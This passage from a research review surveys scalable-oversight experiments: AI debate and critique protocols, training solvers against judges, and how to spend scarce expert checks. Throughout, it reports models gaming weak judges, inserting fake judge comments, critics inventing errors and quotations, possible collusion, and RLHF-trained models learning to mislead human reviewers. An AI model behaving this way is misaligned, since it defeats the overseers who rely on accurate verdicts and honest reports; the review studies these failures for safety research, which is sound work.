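The first condition matters because a judge that copied all the critic's verdicts would get the critic's score, so it would gain only if that score was higher than its own. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after seeing the critique was within 3 points of the critic's. In the GPT-OSS pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge on code, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better.

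In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate still failed in two, so being better at checking isn't enough for debate to work.

Replacing the judge gives further evidence for this condition. Elasky and colleagues rejudged the larger Qwen pairing's code debates with a model the same size as the debaters. They also tried both judges with the simpler prompt, which left out instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct an independent check.

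| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35 billion, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122 billion, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122 billion, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The debate scores barely change, while the consultancy scores rise towards them. The last gain is small enough to be due to chance. About half the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at consultancy. With that prompt, the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. In one case, it described an error that the line directly above the supposed bug prevents.

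For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of the full debates. The GPT-OSS judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

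In one example, a program was supposed to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge went through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic gave the correct minimum, the judge tried a tree with three nodes, found that its total had to be at least 5, and saw that the program accepted totals that were too small.

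In the other case, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input 0. The critic identified that input, but the GPT-OSS judge cited a special rule for it that the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than these examples suggest. No person checked Claude's labels, and both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues suspect in their update that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the drop is large.

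The two conditions are still a hypothesis, because they rest on only five pairings, each between models from the same family. A further test could pair the GPT-OSS judge with a much better critic from another family. If the judge still gained nothing, its failure to check would be the more likely explanation.

### Why one critique was enough

In the successful code and puzzle pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. The critic's first assessment usually contained the useful information, such as an input on which the program fails. The judge can trace the program on that input and check whether it fails, even if the proposer denies the error.

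Extra computing time doesn't explain the gain on code. A second consultant, which wrote and defended its own program, produced no significant improvement with the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller judge worse. A single critique was also cheaper than a full debate. For the Claude pairing, the debate cost $1.55 per puzzle, while a critique cost about $0.76 when the proposer's answer was already available.

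Later rounds may still be useful in other settings. In the theoretical protocols, each round splits a claim that is still too large for the judge to check. The claim that a program fails on one short input needs no further splitting, so these experiments hardly test that part of the theory. The speeches might also be useful in training, even if they rarely change a verdict.

### Mathematics and the choice of measure

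Debate looks less helpful on mathematics when compared with showing the judge only the answer than when compared with consultancy. Two of the three pairings scored significantly higher with debate than with consultancy, including GPT-OSS, which had gained nothing on code. But the GPT-OSS judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. Reading the proposer's defence had lowered its score by almost 7 points, and adding a critic only reversed that loss. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate was 15.5 points better than consultancy but only 4.9 points better than the answer alone.

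A commenter on the update worried that macro-F1 itself favours debate, because consultancy makes judges accept more answers, and a judge can score lower on macro-F1 for accepting too many even if it is no worse at telling right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where 73.7% of the proposer's programs were correct. A judge that accepted programs at random would score 49.8 at the debate judge's acceptance rate and 48.7 at the consultancy judge's. That 1.1-point difference is far too small to explain a gain of 14 points.

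The objection is stronger in mathematics. The larger Qwen judge's balanced accuracy, a measure that doesn't have this problem, rose by 14.3 points on code but only 6.3 in mathematics. Its plain accuracy in mathematics rose by just 2.5 points. Debate helped this judge, but much less than the gain in macro-F1 suggests.

Scoring by final answers also hid a critic's mistake in one of the pilot debates on mathematics. The critic accepted an unproved claim that the whole solution depended on, but the final answer happened to be correct, so the scoring counted the critic as right.

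### Assisted grading

The same commenter objected that this was "a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposer, and neither had to defend a position it thought was false. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was non-adversarial but defended it as the fairest comparison with open consultancy.

The experiment is limited as a test of oversight because its critics were not rewarded for defeating the proposer. When critics were free to agree, they wrongly objected to only about 1% to 2% of all puzzle answers and 3% to 11% of programs. A critic rewarded for defeating the proposer would have a reason to object much more often, and the judge would have to recognise invented errors. Even the cooperative critics sometimes kept asserting errors that did not exist. One traced a correct program but forgot to update a variable, then repeated the faulty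 trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

If the judge mostly copies the critic, a developer could use the critic's verdict directly. That would be sensible when the critic is known to be reliable, but scalable oversight is needed for models that people can't simply trust.

Two opposing answers create a different problem, because both can be wrong. In an earlier experiment, Elasky and Nakasako had two models each write a program and defend it. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. The judge seemed to assume that one of two confident opponents must be right. Elasky and Nakasako later blamed ambiguous instructions and faulty tests for much of debate's poor performance on the original version of this benchmark, so the size of the gap may be misleading. A critic that only assesses one answer avoids this problem, because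 the judge can reject that answer without accepting another.

### Resolving disagreements instead

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the models change their answers during the discussion. Two models, acting as consultants, answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step that accounts for their different answers. On each of up to five turns, they examine it and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop once they agree, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

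The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was initially right. The table gives accuracy averaged over three benchmarks and two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. In double consultancy, the judge reads arguments from two consultants who don't respond to each other.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
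| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution scored 12.9 points higher than debate on average. But debate was a very weak baseline, since one of the two proposed answers was always right and picking between them at random would have scored 50%. Always accepting the stronger consultant's first answer would have scored 2.5 points higher than disagreement resolution, which beat that rule only for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

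The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had very little influence on these results. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and it accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Most of the remaining errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the consultant that was initially right adopts the wrong answer. With two stronger judges, debate did better than disagreement resolution by 3.7 and 2.8 points, perhaps because those judges could learn from the conflict.

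Choosing only questions on which the consultants disagreed also excluded those on which both made the same mistake from the start. In practice, a judge that accepts almost every agreement would approve such mistakes. The method also assumes that the consultants are trying to find the truth. If both wanted the judge to accept a false answer, they would only have to agree on it.

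## Training models through debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most later experimenters only prompted existing models to argue. Training could make debate more or less useful, because a critic that learns to point out errors may also learn to make them up.

A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the QuALITY reading questions. Each debater was assigned an answer to defend, and the judge saw only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the judge did not clearly improve it. After training,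 the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the text.

Refutation seems to have contributed little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Debates that ended before anyone could reply worked as well as longer ones. Arnesen and colleagues measured only the judge's accuracy, but a developer who trains a policy through debate wants to know whether the policy's answers improve.

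### One training step

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in their August 2026 study, whose baseline policy had learned to exploit a fixed judge. In the debate version, one model plays both the solver and the critic:

1. The solver reads a mathematics question, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
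3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. If a share r of the votes favours the solver, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

If the solver wins six of the eight votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The critic gains nothing by agreeing with a correct solution. If the solver would otherwise win seven of the eight votes, a critic that wins one more vote by inventing an error doubles its reward from 0.125 to 0.25.

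The training algorithm has to compare several responses to the same situation, so it randomly picks either the solution turn or the critique turn to sample several times. If it picks the solution, the model writes several solutions, and each gets one critique and a verdict. If it picks the critique, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. The update uses only the responses at the chosen turn. About half of each batch therefore trains the model as a solver and half as a critic, with all updates applied to the same parameters.

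After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say they therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks lead the solver to write correct answers.

### A higher peak that lasted

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the questions resembled AIME problems. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out questions on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

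| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap. The gap is only 4.7 points, so a one-point error in debate's peak would change that share by about 21 percentage points. The baseline figure pools three training runs and the debate figure four, but the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same question as independent.

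The results after the peak matter more than the two points. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, while with debate it levelled off near its peak. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed stable for much longer with debate. Training for too long therefore does much less damage under debate, which is a major advantage because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

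One of the baseline's mistakes shows how little the judge was checking by late in training. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch. In how many different orders could the remaining letters be typed afterwards? The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives straight after lunch, and counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities for the other seven letters. But if k of those seven remain, the secretary may already have typed letter 9 or may type it at any of k + 1 points among them. The correct total is

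Σ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704,

where k runs from 0 to 7 and C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted 128. A critic could have pointed out the false assumption in one sentence.

The baseline policy also learned to write in an authoritative tone and to add comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The debate-trained solver didn't develop these habits, although it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a question faulty.

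Part of debate's stability could come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and the solver had only half of each batch. They don't report a run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate, which would have shown how much slower training delayed the decline. To test whether the players were still changing, they matched each version of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and the reverse. The solver kept improving for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for the first 25%. They found no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

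High reward on new questions is poor evidence that a model is not reward hacking. The baseline learned to exploit the judge faster when the researchers trained it on only a fifth of the questions. The gap between rewards on training questions and held-out questions was also much smaller when the rewards came from a judge than when they came from an answer key. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one question tends to work on others, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A policy may therefore learn such a trick from only a few questions and then use it everywhere.

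### An even weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline exploited this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the judge's loss of accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, the policy came close to the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and one critique. Adding the reply had not helped with the normal judge.

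This is evidence that later speeches can be useful in training, even though they rarely changed a verdict when Elasky and colleagues prompted models to debate. But the speeches were poor. With the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than when the solver could not reply.

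In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer. Its accuracy was low at first, and it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training taught it to ignore the instruction, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the question correctly was an easier way to win. It reached about the same peak accuracy as a normally prompted solver. When trained with the judge alone, it then exploited the judge, as the normal baseline had.

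When the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors during training and the judge kept believing them. The solver's accuracy still peaked at roughly the level it reached with a normally prompted critic. Both players were following a prompt, and a model that had learned the goal of getting a false answer accepted might behave differently. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate reward only if both sides are trying to win, and that two misaligned players could collude.

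### Critics that win too often

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The final runs penalised the critic for exceeding 50, 100 or 150 words but didn't limit its private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver must prepare for any attack. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit does that, but it also stops the critic from explaining errors that need more than 150 words.

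Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect. One critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and another to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, both critics behaved the same way. They pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a question allowed complex numbers.

In a smaller project with less reassuring results, which Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics questions. With a weak judge, debate improved the solver more than the judge's verdict alone did, though less than an answer key did. But the judge rejected more and more correct answers, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a four-turn version, the critic would first agree with the solution, then denounce it in the final speech, when the solver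 could no longer reply.

| | Google DeepMind | Smaller project |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, or the original Qwen3 model |
| Questions | Similar to the AIME | The two hardest levels of MATH |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or about 600 words |
| Judge's accuracy during debate training | Roughly stable | Fell, fastest with the weaker judge |

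The solver could improve while the judge got worse because the algorithm compares attempts at the same question. Suppose 80% of the solver's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are then correct 80% of the time. If the critic lowers those acceptance rates to 35% and 5%, only 47% of the verdicts are correct. But a right answer still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average, so training favours right answers as strongly as before. If the critic goes on to win every time, all answers earn the same reward and training no longer favours right ones.

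Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of the MATH questions. They think this is why the other team handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning. The model's high accuracy could also explain some of the critic's behaviour. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that reports only real errors can win at most 10% of the time, so it has much to gain from inventing errors. The weaker judge probably made it easier to win that way.

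The length limit seems the explanation most worth testing, since DeepMind's critic also took over when it could write as much as it wanted. Running the smaller project again with 100-word critiques would show how much the limit matters. The smaller project also used a single random seed for each setting, and its researchers put more effort into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver exposes a false objection, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

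Several other remedies failed in DeepMind's experiments. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the decline that followed steeper. Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or that used a critic that didn't learn, did no better than the judge alone.

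Rewarding the critic for honesty may not be enough, even when labels are available. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on its own assessment, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed too rarely in response to it.

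### Whether the critic has to learn

DeepMind's failure with fixed critics suggests that the critic must learn alongside the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result with a method that takes less compute and imitates training by selecting among samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in a longer version, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was right.

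The researchers could calculate the effect of stronger optimisation without generating anything new. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, picking the best of n random draws selects the one in position k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. The same formula with the ranking reversed gives the chance that the critic uses a particular critique. Each player can therefore be strengthened separately.

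Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems and Lean proofs but raised it by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic countered both declines, but making the critic stronger barely changed average accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs, where giving the solver more thinking tokens worked better than debate.

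The average combines questions with different results. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding an input on which the program failed. In one of these problems, a walker starts at the centre of a tree and moves at random until it has visited every point. For a centre with two neighbours, the faulty program gives an expected 6 steps. A weak critique also gave 6 and described the program as right in this case. A stronger one gave 4 and completely convinced the judge that the program was wrong. The true answer is 5, since reaching the first neighbour takes one step and reaching the second takes four more on average. The stronger critique used a good counterexample but miscalculated its answer, and the judge still reached the correct verdict.

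A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mostly when the judge's scores were averaged over them, and much less when the critic used only the most damaging one. If this also holds in training, a developer could get much of the benefit without training a critic, by showing the judge several ordinary critiques separately and averaging its scores.

But selecting among samples treats each question separately, so it can't reproduce an important part of training, in which a solver learns a trick on one question and uses it on the next. Over thousands of questions, a solver could learn which errors a fixed critic always misses, while a critic that keeps learning might learn to catch them. This could explain why fixed critics did well in Arcadia's test and badly in DeepMind's. Neither result is firm, since Arcadia's main test used only 28 questions, and DeepMind's runs with fixed critics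 were preliminary.

### A game with four squares of an image

To isolate the effect of optimisation, researchers in 2026 rebuilt a much simpler game, in which Irving and colleagues had tested debate with a judge that sees only a few pixels of an image. In the new version, the judge is a small image classifier that sees four of an image's 36 squares. A consultant names what the image shows and picks the four squares that best persuade the judge. In a debate, a critic picks two of the four squares and tries to make the judge doubt the consultant's answer.

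The players search through the possible choices rather than learning. The researchers vary the players' strength by having them choose at random from their k best options. With k = 1 a player always makes its best move, and with the largest k it picks squares at random.

With a fixed judge, stronger consultants gave worse answers. On one set of handwritten digits, altered to remove simple statistical clues, the consultant named the right digit 94.7% of the time with random squares and 72.0% of the time at full strength. With a critic of equal strength, accuracy was 93.0%. Across six sets of images, the consultant's accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, while accuracy in debate stayed within about 4 points of its starting level.

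But debate hardly improved on that starting level. With random squares, the consultant's best answer is the one the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four. Even at the best setting, debate beat this average by less than 3 points. When the researchers trained the judge on the squares that each game's players chose, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy.

In this game, the critic mainly kept the other player from exploiting a fixed judge. It did little to help the judge settle questions it couldn't settle alone, which is the benefit the theory predicts. DeepMind's results fit this pattern, with a small gain in peak accuracy and a larger one in stability. But the game is far simpler than a written argument. Random squares usually indicate the right digit, while random lines from a book provide little evidence on most questions, and players can't split a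 claim about an image into smaller ones.

### Splitting claims with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns probabilities to them. Both players started as copies of a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, and larger models judged the final claims.

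The estimator learned from those verdicts with the loss (y − p)², where p was the probability it gave a claim and y was the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The prover learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding claims the estimator got badly wrong and for reaching correct answers. The estimator updated every round and the prover every fifth round, so that the estimator could keep up with the prover, as the theory requires.

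Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not be learnable by gradient-based training, and they describe the failure as structural, not a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't support this, because training barely changed the prover. The KL divergence between the prover and its starting point stayed almost flat, and with at most 100 rounds and an update every fifth, the prover had no more than 20 updates in the main experiment. We can't tell from so little training how the prover would eventually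 behave under the protocol's incentives.

An experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model can still show that the protocol needs a certain level of skill before training can begin. If the prover can't split a claim sensibly, the verdict on a sub-claim gives almost no evidence about the original claim, and the reward is mostly noise. But the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with a model that can split claims well. The 8-billion-parameter run doesn't settle this either, because it completed only 120 rounds in four days. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations, and they did not test whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments. They recommend checking that the models can produce coherent sub-claims and calibrated probabilities before training them against each other.

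### Questions with known answers

All the language-model experiments used tasks with known answers, such as mathematics, programming and reading questions, but developers need debate most for tasks whose answers nobody knows, such as open-ended research.

Critics may be more dangerous when their objections are hard to test, as with research plans. In mathematics, an objection is often easy to test, and the judge in DeepMind's study rejected some of the critic's bluffs by working through the algebra. A critic of a research plan can always find something the plan leaves out. The judge then has to decide how much the omission matters, and forceful language could influence that decision more than it would a calculation.

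Testing debate on math questions with short answers may, in one respect, have made it look worse than it is. DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Even after the critic had exposed a false step, the judge might therefore still have to solve the question itself. If the task were to judge the argument, as it is with a proof, one confirmed error would often be enough to reject it.

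Kenton and colleagues suggest studying open-ended tasks with small models as the players and judge, and a more powerful model in place of the answer key. This would show whether debate brings the policy closer to the stronger model's standard. It could not reveal mistakes that the small judge and the stronger model share, like those that made Liu and colleagues' policies look successful. Elasky and colleagues advise first checking that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a new kind of task, this check has the same difficulty, because it requires some answers that someone has independently checked.

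## How to use scarce human checks

Checks by qualified people are expensive. If checking one research proof takes a month, checking 60 would take five years of specialist work. Developers therefore need to know which answers to check and how much they can conclude from a given number of checks.

### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose a judge has accepted thousands of answers, and an expert checks n of them, drawn at random. If a share p of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that the expert finds no error is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

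(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a developer checks 60 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.9% of all accepted answers are wrong. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. One error among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the expert notices every error. If the expert misses half of them, the bound doubles to nearly 10%. Estimating how many correct answers the judge rejects requires a separate sample, because this one includes only accepted answers.

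The bound applies only to the policy that wrote the sampled answers. In the earlier example of a judge that accepts persuasive errors slightly more often than correct answers, about 21% of the accepted answers are wrong after one round of training and 52% after ten. An audit from the first round would be badly out of date by the tenth, so each audit needs a random sample of the current policy's answers.

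A developer who audited several versions and released whichever one passed would often release one that passed by luck. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong in every version, a sample of 60 has a 4.6% chance of containing no errors, and across ten such audits the chance of at least one error-free sample is 38%. Keeping that overall chance below 5% takes about 104 checks per audit.

### Random checks and disagreements

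Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong. A second grader objects to 100 of the 1,000, including 30 of the wrong ones. An expert who checks 100 answers at random will find about five errors, while one who checks the 100 disputed answers will find 30. Checking disputed answers is much better for correcting rewards and collecting examples to train the judge on.

But checks on disagreements can't reveal the 20 errors that both graders accepted, and training will go on rewarding them. Grayzel's panel of three models unanimously accepted 310 proofs, including 45 that experts had failed. Checking only disagreements would have caught none of the 45, and DeepSeek's rule for sending doubtful proofs to experts has the same gap. A random sample of 60 from the 310 would have contained about nine of them. It is sensible to use some checks on disputed answers and the rest on a random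 sample of undisputed ones, and to report the two error rates separately.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar way of dividing the work. An AI rater and crowd workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the workers' majority verdict 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

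The AI made about 111 mistakes on the 280 uncertain sentences and about 125 on the ones it was confident about, so even perfect human verdicts on the uncertain sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Experts who can't settle a question may still know that one of the answers is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial labels, combined with a few full ones. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model chose the excluded option on 5% of questions, about 15% of its answers are wrong, because each wrong answer it gave had a one in three chance of being excluded. When no check finds an error, about 180 partial checks give the same 5% upper bound on the error rate as 60 full ones. The estimate will be too optimistic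 if experts tend to exclude absurd options that the model would never choose.

### Checking with a model's help

AI help could make each expert check faster or more reliable. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other people then looked for problems, some of them with eight model-written critiques. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the objections valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help did not simply produce more bad objections.

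Nat McAleese and colleagues turned to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and rated critiques of them. They recorded separately whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or quibbles. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. The human reviewer in such a team may add little beyond formal approval.

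Jain and colleagues therefore tried nine kinds of help on the sentences where people had the advantage. Only showing workers the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. This raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing workers two opposing arguments made no measurable difference in either case.

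As the workers gained experience, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first round of the study to 82.7% in the last. By then even quotations, the best kind of help, no longer made them more accurate, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer therefore can't test an assistant once and assume that it will keep helping. The workers were also checking single factual claims, which a quotation can often settle, but it seldom settles whether a step in a proof is valid.

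Longer work is harder to inspect. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people reading a detailed record of an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. Designs that focused on the steps gave people useful context but could lead them to trust the agent too much.

### Answers that win approval

Training can make a policy's errors harder for people to find, even when nobody intends it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, which were scored by a reward model trained on human judgements. In the other, the models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that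 people mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in share of answers people approved | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
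| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models cited invented or cherry-picked evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less when they were wrong, so the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, probably caused the problem.

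Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers may be misled too. Under the audit formula, 60 clean checks establish that the error rate is below 5% if reviewers catch every wrong answer, but only that it is below about 16% if they accept 70.2% of wrong answers. Reviewers with more time or expertise would presumably do better than people given three minutes, but an expert's error rate on earlier answers may not hold for a policy trained to win approval.

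### Research that confirms a wrong answer

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a study led by Modulo Research, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated their confidence in each option, read GPT-4's answer, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research.

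The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer. In the first of two waves, the guided group did significantly worse. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

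Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. Many took finding no contradictory evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Someone who weighed evidence correctly would on average become less confident in wrong answers, at least on the log-odds scale that Recchia and colleagues used. A lack of useful evidence therefore can't by itself explain the rise in confidence. But there were only 12 wrong answers, and the questions may have been unusually misleading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an extended version of the paper, recommends testing whether extra time helps or harms judges who start with a false belief.

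Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching experiment in Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6, and those who sent none did best. They suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't.

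This strategy can look like oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 47.5%. If they instead use the answers of a model that is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, their score rises to 30% + 70% × 70%, or 79%, even though they catch none of its mistakes on the questions they couldn't already answer. The gain over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts are only weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in the questions about long passages.

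### Reasoning that a weaker reader can follow

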